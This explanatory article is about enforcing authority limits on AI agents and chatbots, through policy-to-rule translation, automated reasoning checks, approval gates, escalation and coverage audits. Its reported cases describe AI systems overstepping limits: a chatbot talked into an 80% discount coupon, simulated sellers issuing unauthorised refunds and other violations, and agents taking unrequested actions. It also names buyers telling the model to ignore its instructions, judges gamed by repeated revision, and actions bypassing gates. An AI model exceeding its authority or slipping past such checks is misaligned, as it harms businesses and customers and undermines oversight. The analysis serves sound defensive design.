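AWS offers a narrower kind of translation in AgentCore. A developer writes a rule in English, and the service converts it to Cedar, using the gateway's list of tools and their inputs. The developer has to state who may do what, and under which conditions. AWS calls "Allow processing refunds under $500" incomplete because it doesn't specify who may process them.

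AWS also warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable" and against "A or B and C" without brackets. If a manual says that the assistant may give a discount to "Gold customers or new customers with a manager's approval", the developer has to decide whether Gold customers need the approval too. So the service translates rules that someone has already made precise, which is much easier than translating a whole manual.

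The generated rule can go through the same automated checks as a hand-written Cedar rule, but these checks do not compare it with the developer's English sentence. If the developer wrote 500 and the service wrote 5,000, the checks would not detect the error. AWS lists a separate step for verifying that the rule matches the requirement, and the developer should not skip it.

### What no checker can settle

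The confirmation clause is ambiguous, and better software can't resolve that. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 changes against the clauses in their hand-written rules. Its judgments differed from the rules' results in 77 cases. The model got the facts wrong in 30 of these, but 43 were differences of interpretation, mostly about how many changes a "yes" covers or whether the agent had listed the details properly.

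Under NOMOS, a customer's yes covers one attempt at one change. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's second attempt because the first had used up the yes. The agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Another company might reasonably let the yes cover the retry, but only someone responsible for the policy can decide that.

A clear clause can still become a wrong rule that no consistency check will catch. For example, comparing the generated rules with the hand-written ones did not expose the mistaken rule against cabin upgrades, because both sets contained it. Kang and colleagues found two more errors when they compared their generated checklist with the policy by hand. The checklist gave some passengers three free bags instead of four, and it left out the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip.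 A second model had reviewed the checklist and missed both errors.

### Who signs off

The person who approves the translation of the policy into rules should have the authority to set the limit. For discounts, that might be the head of sales. An engineer who decides what an unclear clause means in effect changes the assistant's authority, perhaps without the power to do so. The engineer should instead confirm that each condition reads the right record and that the gate covers every tool the limit applies to.

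VeriGuard can run without a user to answer its questions, and it then chooses the most plausible reading. Questions about an authority limit should go to the policy's owner.

Kang and colleagues' review is a useful model because it checked the policy against the checklist and the checklist against the policy. They looked for a checklist item for each of the 43 requirements and found 34 exact matches, eight partial ones and one omission. They then looked for a basis in the policy for each of the 48 checklist items and found none for two of them. A review that starts only from the generated rules would miss requirements that the rules left out.

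Comparing each rule with its source sentence can miss errors, since the cabin rule looks correct until one reads the clause that permits upgrades. The owner should therefore also decide the right outcome for a set of sample requests before seeing the rules' results. For the quoting assistant, these might include a quote at exactly 10% off, one slightly over 10%, and one within 10% but below the price floor. After each revision of the manual, the owner can update the expected outcomes and the engineer can rerun the samples.

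## How are recommendations and promises made in text checked?

A gate applies a company's rules only to tool calls, however well those rules translate its policy. A chatbot can promise a refund, and an assistant can tell a loan officer that an applicant qualifies, without calling any tool.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a small UK shop where a customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the chatbot to offer a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot wrote out a coupon code. The shop's ordering system rejected the code, so the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, paid a deposit and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The only source is a social media post, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, the ordering system enforced the limit, but the customer still had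 a written promise of the discount.

### When a promise binds the company

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what an organisation has given its representative, such as the quoting assistant's 10% discount limit. Apparent authority depends on what the organisation leads outsiders to believe. If a company's conduct gives a customer good reason to think that its representative may agree a price, the deal can bind the company even if its internal rules forbade it. Customers see an official chat window that regularly quotes prices, but not the approval matrix, so they may reasonably believe the assistant has that authority.

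Hinojosa argues that courts should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises on this basis, because customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorised. Her article is a student's argument about what the law should be. Even on her view, the customer's belief must be reasonable, which is harder to claim if the customer spent an hour pushing the chatbot to an 80% discount.

The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and rests on a different legal ground. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy ruled out applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that explained this. Moffatt bought two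 flights for $1,630.36, applied, and got no refund.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the company was careless in making the statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

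The tribunal awarded compensation instead of enforcing a promise, and its decision does not mention apparent authority. It set damages at $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Keeping the promise would have cost about the same, but the two amounts can differ. If apparent authority made the $17,000 quote binding, the company would have to sell at that price, but if the quote was only a careless misstatement, the company would owe what the customer lost by relying on it, which could be nothing. Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it cited in its defence, so the case doesn't settle whether clear terms would have protected it.

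Courts in Germany and China reached different results in 2026, on different facts. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a German cosmetic clinic whose chatbot gave its two managing directors specialist medical titles they did not hold. The clinic admitted the error and changed the chatbot, but a consumer association sued. The law firm Härting reports that on 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal. Later in May, a regional court in Munich held a search engine directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews (LG München I, 2026). Both German cases concern false statements, so neither decides whether a chatbot can commit a company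 to a discount.

The Hangzhou Internet Court considered a chatbot's promise to pay a user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong about a university campus. The chatbot had invented the campus and insisted that it existed. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026 and that the judgment is final. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration of intent. According to Sixth Tone, it added that the developer had not authorised the system to make one on the developer's behalf. The promise was unrelated to anything the developer sold. A shop's chatbot that offers a discount on the shop's own goods is arguably closer to the Air Canada case than to this one.

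A company therefore cannot rely on its internal limits to protect it from what its chatbot writes, so it has good reason to check the text before a customer reads it.

### Translating an answer into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, test whether a written answer agrees with a company's policy. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), written by AWS employees, illustrates the method with a mortgage example.

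The company first uploads its lending policy, and a language model extracts variables and rules. Each variable has a name, a type and a description. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists four types: true or false, whole number, decimal number, and one value from a fixed list. The description matters most for accuracy. If a variable holds months of employment, the description should tell the models to convert "2 years" to 24. One rule in the mortgage policy is:

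```
(=> (< downPaymentPercentage 20.0)
    (not (= mortgageType CONVENTIONAL)))
```

The arrow means "if, then", and each operator comes before the values it applies to. In English, if the down payment is below 20% of the price, the mortgage is not conventional.

Suppose a chatbot says that a customer with $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. Several language models independently translate the exchange into the policy's variables. The down payment and price become the premises (the stated facts), and the customer's qualifying for a conventional mortgage becomes the claim.

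A solver then compares the claim with the rules. It calculates the down payment as 30,000 / 350,000 × 100 = 8.57%, which is below the 20% minimum, so the rule excludes a conventional mortgage. The answer is invalid, and the finding includes the rule that the answer broke. The customer would need to put down at least $70,000.

There are several other verdicts. The examples below assume that the policy contains only this rule.

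| Verdict | Meaning | Example on the $350,000 house |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the claim | "$30,000 down is not enough for a conventional mortgage" |
| Invalid | They prove the claim false | "$30,000 down is enough" |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "$70,000 down is enough" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | The customer mentions already having a conventional mortgage with 10% down |
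| Ambiguous | The models' translations disagree | "With 30 down, you qualify" |

Two further results cover text that is too complex and text that the models cannot express in the policy's variables.

The verdict on $70,000 is satisfiable because the rule excludes down payments below 20% but does not guarantee a mortgage to everyone who pays 20% or more. Without another rule that guarantees one, the solver cannot prove the answer, even if the bank would lend.

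In the ambiguous example, one model might read "30 down" as $30,000 and another as 30%. Only the first reading makes the answer invalid. The service returns both readings with sample values that show the difference, so the application can ask the customer which one is right. By default, all the translations must agree. A company can lower this threshold to get more definite verdicts, but more of them will be based on a wrong translation.

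Several models can misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement does not prove that a translation is correct. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes an alternative that reaches its verdict without a language model. It uses fixed linguistic rules to derive the possible meanings of a sentence, then uses a solver to compare them with the model's translation.

### What a valid answer leaves unchecked

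A valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. If the chatbot writes "You qualify, and we'll waive the fee" and the policy has no variable for fees, the solver can confirm the eligibility claim without checking the promise to waive the fee. The service lists the parts it could not translate, but the application has to read that list before it sends the answer.

The premises are also unverified. If a customer claims to have $80,000 for the down payment, the check uses that figure whether or not it is true. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service validates exactly the content it receives and offers no protection against prompt injection. As with a guard model, the application would have to supply the trusted facts.

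The service only reports its findings and leaves any blocking to the application. If the developer doesn't write code to do this, invalid answers are logged but still reach customers. AWS recommends sending valid answers and withholding invalid ones. For satisfiable answers, the application can add the missing conditions, ask the customer about them or include a caveat.

The service can check only complete answers, but many chatbots display each word as the model produces it. In those chatbots, the customer reads the promise before the check begins.

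### The 99 percent claim

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This figure refers to the system's precision. Buliani and colleagues write that, on a public dataset from Carnegie Mellon, over 99% of the answers the system marked valid were valid.

The paper they cite reports a different measure. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. Of these, 1,131 concerned correct answers and 558 concerned answers that the check should not have approved. It approved 169 correct answers and 10 others. From these counts,

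soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%,

precision = 169/(169 + 10) = 94.4%,

recall = 169/1,131 = 14.9%.

The 99% figure is soundness, which An and colleagues define as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The system's precision, meaning how often it was right when it called an answer valid, was 94.4%. The first version of the paper, from 2025, gives 99.2% for soundness and 92.6% for precision, so Buliani and colleagues' description fits neither version. Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is right. With the same error rates and a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, precision would be about 98.7%.

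A check can raise its soundness by approving fewer answers, and one that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises soundness, so they also report recall. The recall figure means the system left about 85% of the correct answers unconfirmed.

They defend this trade-off because a wrong approval can harm a customer, while an unconfirmed answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a person. In a separate test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers rated valid from 9% to 46%. People had reviewed and corrected those policies first, whereas the rules behind the 99.4% figure were the model's unedited output.

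Such corrections take several hours but seem worthwhile. One airline's refund policy denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, then listed exceptions further on. The model had turned both parts into rules without connecting them, so a correct answer about a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding was judged impossible. Correcting the rules raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated the two wrong approvals. However, only 18 answers in the test deserved rejection, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%. Whoever made the corrections had also used some of the test questions to do so.

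An and colleagues made most of the wrong answers in the main test by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. None of the errors came from a real chatbot, and the researchers note that real mistakes may look different.

Low recall also raises the cost of review. Buliani and colleagues estimate that the system would cost $13.60 a month to check 100,000 short conversations, compared with $80,000 for people to review them all. If the system confirmed 46% after revision and people reviewed the rest, the human review would still cost $43,200 at their rates.

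### A second model as judge

A simpler check is to give another language model the policy and the answer and ask it whether the answer is correct. An and colleagues compared several such judges with their own system. Two of those judges appear here, along with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between a model's repeated answers.

| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Precision |
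|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Judge, three verdicts that must agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 89.2% |

Amazon's system approved the fewest wrong answers of the four, but mostly because it approved so few answers overall. Randomly discarding 73% of the reasoning judge's approvals would leave about 169 correct answers and 13 wrong ones. Amazon's system did slightly better, with 10 wrong ones, but the difference could be chance. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

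The solver has a clearer advantage on calculations with several conditions. In An and colleagues' example, a park charges a senior $35.75 in the low season, and a visitor has $35.40. A chatbot says this is not enough. But the visitor can buy $15 of credit for $9. This reduces the senior discount from 40% to 25% but brings the total down to about $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 accepted the chatbot's answer.

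Judges also become less reliable when a chatbot can revise its answer until the judge approves. In one experiment, a single judge based on Sonnet 3.7 approved 42% of answers at first and 95% after one revision. After up to ten revisions, it had approved answers to all 14 test questions that could not be answered from the documents, while Amazon's system had approved an answer to one. A company that uses a judge this way should limit the number of revisions and test the final answers separately.

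### Recommendations as forms

Both methods have to interpret prose, but a company can avoid much of that interpretation by having the assistant fill in a form. For the mortgage, the form might contain an application number, a loan type from a fixed list, a recommendation to approve or decline, and a reason.

Ordinary software can then check the recommendation without anyone having to translate a sentence into logic. It can look up the price and the down payment under the application number, calculate that the down payment is 8.57% of the price, and reject a recommendation to approve a conventional loan.

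The fields need to be defined as carefully as the variables in Amazon's policies. AWS advises adding "other" or "none" to a fixed list, because otherwise a case that fits none of the options has to be recorded under the wrong one. Conditions that can occur together need separate fields. For example, an applicant can be both a veteran and a teacher, but a single "customer type" field would record only one.

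The free-text reason remains a weak point. An assistant could select "decline" and then write that the officer should make an exception. Software that checks only the fields would miss this, so a model judge could compare the reason with the recommendation. Forms also work only for decisions where the company knows in advance which facts matter. An adviser's explanation of an unusual income history, for example, won't fit in a list.

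### Fixed wording for commitments

For promises to customers, the company can have software supply the wording instead of the model. For example, when a customer asks for a price, the assistant might request an offer for item 12 at 8% off. That request is a tool call, so a gate can check it like any other. If it passes, the software inserts an approved sentence with the item, the price and an expiry date.

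Approved wording can still be wrong or out of date. The tribunal in *Moffatt* drew no distinction between a static page and a chatbot, so a wrong template could create the same liability. It would also misinform every customer who received it. Someone has to update the templates whenever the policy changes.

The model can also make a promise in the text around the template, such as "and I'm sure we can do better next month". The company can instruct it not to, and use a judge model or a content classifier to look for offers outside the approved sentences. Either will miss some offers, so the chat window should also tell customers that only offers in the approved format are binding. Hinojosa would give such a notice little weight, and the link to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada from liability. Liang reports, however, that clear warnings have helped AI providers in Chinese courts.

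### Matching the check to the reader

A loan officer can question advice before acting on it, so an unconfirmed recommendation leads to a few minutes of checking rather than a broken promise. A form therefore suits the recommendation itself, and a model judge is adequate for the explanation. Automated Reasoning checks can help with questions about the policy, because the officer can look at the rule behind a verdict and may notice if it is wrong. If the officer tends to accept whatever the assistant recommends, the advice needs nearly as strict a check as a decision.

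A customer has no such chance to correct the assistant and may book a flight within minutes. The assistant should therefore state prices, refunds and eligibility in fixed wording, with the facts taken from records. Amazon's checks suit other, general questions, such as how a refund policy works, provided the application holds each answer until the verdict arrives. An and colleagues report average delays of 5 to 15 seconds, which is slow for a chat but tolerable for an email. If the verdict is still not "valid" after a revision or two, the assistant can quote the policy and offer to pass the question to someone with the authority to answer it.

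## What should happen to a decision that exceeds the limit?

If a customer asks for a price of $17,000 and the quoting assistant can go no lower than $18,000, a flat refusal could lose a sale that a manager would have approved. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, describe a gate that can do four things with a proposed action:

| Outcome | What the gate does | The $17,000 quote |
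|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs the action unchanged | Correct only if a manager or director made the decision |
| Revise | Changes the action, then runs it | The customer gets a quote at $18,000 |
| Block | Runs nothing | The customer gets no quote |
| Escalate | Holds the action until someone with more authority decides | The sales manager considers the 15% discount |

The company's decision table sends this request to a sales manager. Revising it first may save the manager some work, because a customer who asks for $17,000 may accept $18,000. If they don't, the assistant can still escalate. Blocking without escalation suits requests that nobody is allowed to approve, such as a price of $13,000.

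Revising an offer is safer than revising a payment. A customer can turn down an $18,000 quote, but in Stettler and colleagues' experiment, some agents paid partial refunds that the customer had not agreed to. A gate that reduces a refund should therefore offer the smaller sum and wait for the customer's answer before paying.

### Fifty hostile buyers

Shi and colleagues tested their control layer in simulated price negotiations. They used a language model to invent 50 difficult buyers, based on tactics in real bargaining transcripts. Some buyers claimed financial ruin or threatened to shame the seller publicly. Others tried to obtain the seller's bank details, told the model to ignore its instructions, refused to say what they wanted, or wasted time.

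The seller's floor was $90, the buyer's limit was $120 and the opening price was $180. A negotiation could last up to ten rounds. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the seller. Its proposals took effect immediately unless the control layer was in place, in which case software first checked each one against price limits, role permissions and privacy rules.

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
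|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with an unsafe action | 88% | 0% |
| Negotiations that reached a deal | 94% | 96% |
| Negotiations that reached a valid deal | 12% | 96% |
| Average rounds | 5.36 | 2.58 |
| Average seller reward | 26.95 | 18.39 |

A deal is valid if the seller broke no rule while negotiating it. Without the layer, the seller committed 205 violations in the 50 negotiations.

The gate enforces the same constraints that the scoring uses, as in Sankar and colleagues' test, so the fall to 0% is less impressive than it looks. The 96% rate of valid deals is more informative because it shows that the negotiations could continue after the gate intervened.

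Shi and colleagues count 48 "escalations", but in each case the software revised the proposal and no person reviewed it. If the seller proposed $85, for example, the software changed the price to $90 and sent that to the buyer. The study therefore provides no evidence about human approval.

### Blocking and revising

A separate comparison, again with 50 buyers, shows how much the automatic revision contributed.

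| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Policy in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Price floor only | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Monitor that allows or blocks | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
| Control layer without revision | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Putting the policy in the prompt made no measurable difference, since 94% and 98% are only two negotiations apart. The blocking monitor prevented every violation, but far fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Negotiations with the monitor lasted more than eight rounds on average, so many probably ran out of time while the seller kept making proposals that the monitor blocked.

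Shi and colleagues also compared their control layer with ToolGuard, which turns policy documents into guard code, on the same 50 buyer profiles. Neither let a violation through, but ToolGuard reached valid deals in 60% of negotiations and the control layer in 100%. ToolGuard blocked 71 of 74 proposals, and the seller got only one retry after a block in this setup. Shi and colleagues do not claim that ToolGuard is inherently weaker. More retries, or a message stating which prices would pass, might have closed much of the gap.

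Repeated blocks can also lead to escalation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an automatic reviewer can block an action and return the reason so the agent can look for a safer way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. Similarly, a quoting assistant that keeps proposing forbidden prices could hand the customer to a salesperson.

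### What a fixed correction costs

In the main test, the seller's reward is its margin above $90, with losses counted as zero, minus 10 cents per round. The average margin works out at about $27.50 without the layer and about $18.65 with it, a drop of roughly a third. This may be partly because a price corrected to the floor is the lowest the seller is allowed to accept.

Shi and colleagues argue that, without the layer, violations had inflated the reward. That may be partly right, because deals that broke the rules still earned their full margin. The effect also varied by model, with the reward falling from 22.71 to 18.24 when Gemini 3.1 was the seller but rising from 19.72 to 21.67 with Qwen-3.5.

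The rewards also suggest that few of GPT-5.4's unguarded sales were below the floor. A buyer who stays within the $120 limit can give the seller a margin of at most $30, so an average of $27.50 could not include many sales that earned nothing, unless other buyers paid more than $120. Many of the violations were probably something else, such as unauthorised refunds or moving the payment off the platform. In the separate comparison, however, enforcing the floor alone cut the share of negotiations with a violation by more than half, so low prices were clearly a factor there.

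Buyers can also exploit a fixed correction. If every offer below $90 is raised to $90, a buyer can discover the floor and then refuse to pay more. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it. The quoting assistant would have the same problem if it answered every request below $18,000 with an $18,000 quote, because regular customers would learn to ask for $17,000. Repeating the assistant's previous offer would reveal less about the floor.

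### Who may approve

An escalated request needs an approver who has authority over that decision and did not make the request. A sales manager can approve a 15% discount for a salesperson's customer. If the manager requested the quote from the assistant herself, the company has to decide whether her authority is enough or a second manager must agree.

The assistant must not be able to approve its own request either. If it can click the approve button while the manager is signed in, a recorded approval doesn't prove that she saw the request. Vuppala recommends in Biometric Update that approving higher-risk requests require something the assistant cannot produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

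Having a second AI system approve decisions adds little independent checking if both systems make the same mistakes. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop experiment, the "CEO" agent ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. Anthropic reports that the CEO denied over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but authorised about eight times as many. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Anthropic says that the CEO shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. A different model might have different ones, but it would still need a firm limit on what it can approve.

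### What an approval covers

The manager's approval should cover only one quote to this customer for item 12 at $17,000. Otherwise the assistant could get approval for $17,000 and issue a quote at $15,000, or issue the approved quote twice. The approval should also expire if the assistant doesn't use it by a stated time.

Many agent products don't limit an approval to a single, exact call by default. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) audits the approval features of software for running agents. In the eight cases where it could test whether an approval was tied to the exact call, three passed, one passed partially and four failed. In five cases, an approved action could run twice if someone restored the run to an earlier state and resumed it, because the approval had no expiry or one-time code. The audit covers the documented features, so developers may have added stronger ones.

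A safer design saves the complete call before requesting approval. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system stores the tool's name and inputs, sends the request to the designated approver, and runs the stored call once it is approved, so the agent cannot change the price in between. Meanwhile, the agent can tell the customer about the wait and continue with other work. If the approver says no, the agent receives the reason.

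Single-use approvals need a rule for failures. In *Agenra* (2026), an approval counts as used even if the tool fails, which prevents duplicates but may force the manager to approve the same quote again. Vuppala's design lets the agent repeat an identical request after a timeout. The receiving system recognises the repeat and returns the original tracking number without creating a second request.

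The facts can change while a request waits. If the list price rises to $22,000 after the manager approves $17,000, the discount becomes 22.7%, which is above her limit. The gate should therefore repeat the authority check just before it issues the quote. It should also repeat the check if the manager edits the price, which some agent software allows. At a list price of $20,000, an edit to $15,500 would make the discount 22.5%, which would need a director's approval.

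### Six hours of review

Approval takes people's time. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 quotes a day and escalates 6% of them, and each takes a manager three minutes:

2,000 × 0.06 × 3 minutes = 360 minutes, or six hours.

This would fill most of one manager's day. A busy morning would create a queue, and customers who wrote in the evening would wait until the next day. If the share rose to 12%, the company would need a second manager.

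Software can add to the load by letting an agent request approval too freely. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that a single model turn could raise 20 pending approvals in the five runtimes with a built-in pause for approval. A company can limit an agent's open requests, and it should decide what happens if nobody answers. The request could go to a named deputy or lapse, but silence should not count as approval.

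Three minutes may also be too short for a careful review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a hidden error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Reviewing a quote may take less time, because the 10.8 minutes includes fixing the code and a quote is simpler than a program. But at 10.8 minutes each, the 120 daily reviews would take 21.6 hours.

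### How often people catch errors

People approve most of what programming agents ask to do. Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's first post on auto mode, a setting that replaces most of those prompts with automatic review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests they look harder at some decisions than at others.

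To measure carelessness more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making automatic review the default. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, so employees reviewing real quotes might be more careful. The planted commands may also have been unusually easy for the software. In the earlier post, the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

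*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study outside programming in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People approved these seven actions 40.3% of the time when they had to decide on every action, and 46.1% of the time when a model handled some of the routine ones.

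A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions referred to them. The groups' approval rates are not directly comparable, because the third group saw only the actions that its rules hadn't already settled. But the share of all unrequested actions that it blocked was also about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. No real money was at stake. In a company, a manager might approve an escalated decision with little scrutiny, so that escalation only delays it. Software should therefore enforce the $14,000 floor without asking anyone.

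Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved only 28 of 71 hidden errors, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. They readily noticed errors when an automatic check failed visibly.

An approval request should show why the decision needs attention. For the $17,000 quote, it could give the list price, the 15% discount, the assistant's limit and what similar customers paid. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt didn't make the effects of the command clear, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

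*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Oversight did help in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they also paid less attention to parts of the page that the agent wasn't using.

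A company can test its reviewers by planting errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. It could add a few quotes that a manager should reject and count how many she catches, as long as none can reach a customer. The paper also recommends dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a reason to approve quotes without checking them.

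### Choosing the threshold

Escalating a decision is worthwhile if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of review and delay:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *w*.

Here *p* is the chance that the proposed decision is wrong, *r* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, *L* is the loss that the correction avoids, *c* is the cost of the review, and *w* is the expected cost of the wait.

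Suppose 30% of customers who ask for more than 10% off would have paid $18,000, and a manager recognises 60% of them. Correcting a $17,000 quote to $18,000 saves $1,000, so escalation saves an average of 0.3 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $180. Three minutes of the manager's time costs $3. If the wait drives away one customer in 100 and each lost sale costs $4,000 in profit, the expected cost of delay is $40. The $180 saving exceeds the $43 total cost, so the company should escalate.

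At a price of $17,800, a correction saves only $200, and escalation gains an average of $36 but still costs $43. The gain equals the cost at a price of about $17,760, so on these numbers the assistant's limit should be slightly above 11%.

The savings from escalation depend heavily on how many unnecessary discounts the reviewer catches. If the manager caught only 13.6% of them, matching the testers' rate in Anthropic's study, escalating the $17,000 quote would save about $41 and no longer cover its cost. Raising the assistant's limit wouldn't prevent the unnecessary discounts, so the company would do better to improve the reviews or have the gate revise the price.

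The catch rate also depends on the limit, because a lower one sends reviewers more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who get tired and finds that more oversight helps up to a point and then makes results worse. This result comes from a simulation, and the data come from 125 actions by coding agents, so a sales department can't use them to work out where that point lies for its own reviewers.

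A company can estimate the review workload from its own records. If half of the 120 escalated quotes were for discounts between 10% and 12%, raising the limit to 12% would cut review time from six hours to three. The head of sales has to decide whether that saving justifies the larger discounts the assistant could then give on all its quotes, including to customers who would have settled for 10%.

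A threshold should depend on how easily a decision can be undone as well as on the amount. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and by the damage they could do. In this framework, software blocks the dangerous actions, allows those with little risk, and sends the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. A bank transfer may therefore need approval at a lower amount than store credit that the company can cancel.

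For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which a person can stop the action. For example, a manager could have ten minutes to stop a quote slightly above the assistant's limit. The company would have to authorise this explicitly, because a quote that goes out when nobody objects is the assistant's own decision.

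## How can an organisation show that its checks ran and were correct?

Suppose an auditor asks the company to show that its quoting assistant stayed within authority all year. A log full of "allow" results isn't enough. It can't include quotes that never reached the gate, and the gate may have applied an old rule or a wrong one. The company needs separate evidence on three points:

| | Question | Main evidence |
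|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Did every relevant decision pass through the check? | Comparison of the company's ledger with the gate's log |
| Operation | Did the check apply the rule version in force? | Decision records, recalculated |
| Design | Does the rule say what the policy means? | Tests at each limit, reviewed by the policy's owner |

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect the errors it targets when everyone follows it. The operation is effective if the control worked that way throughout the audit period. The gate that refused refunds of exactly $500 operated consistently but had a faulty design. A perfect rule that someone switched off for a week in May had an effective design but failed in operation. Poor coverage is a design failure if the company never connected a tool to the gate, and an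 operating failure if someone got round the gate later.

### Measuring coverage

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which of an agent's actions a control actually evaluates. They list 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight arrangements of controls. These range from no control to one inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files or network connections.

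The test runs the same 15 actions each time, with no language model choosing them. It first sends one action that the policy must refuse, and starts measuring only once the control has refused it and logged the refusal. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happens. The software then compares the control's log with the sensor's record and classifies each action as "checked" if the control evaluated it, "prevented" if something outside the policy stopped it, such as a blocked network route, or "bypassed" if neither happened.

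| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls sent over the web protocol HTTP | Checked only those tool calls |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | Also prevented two direct connections |
| The agent program's own permission system plus a gateway | Checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions bypassed it |
| ActPlane, a control inside the kernel | Checked seven of those eight other actions, but all seven tool calls bypassed it |

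The eight other actions included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and connecting directly to the network. Between them, the last two controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together. The kernel control would have been less useful for an authority check because it monitors file names and network addresses. It could detect that the assistant had contacted the quoting system, but not that the discount was 15%.

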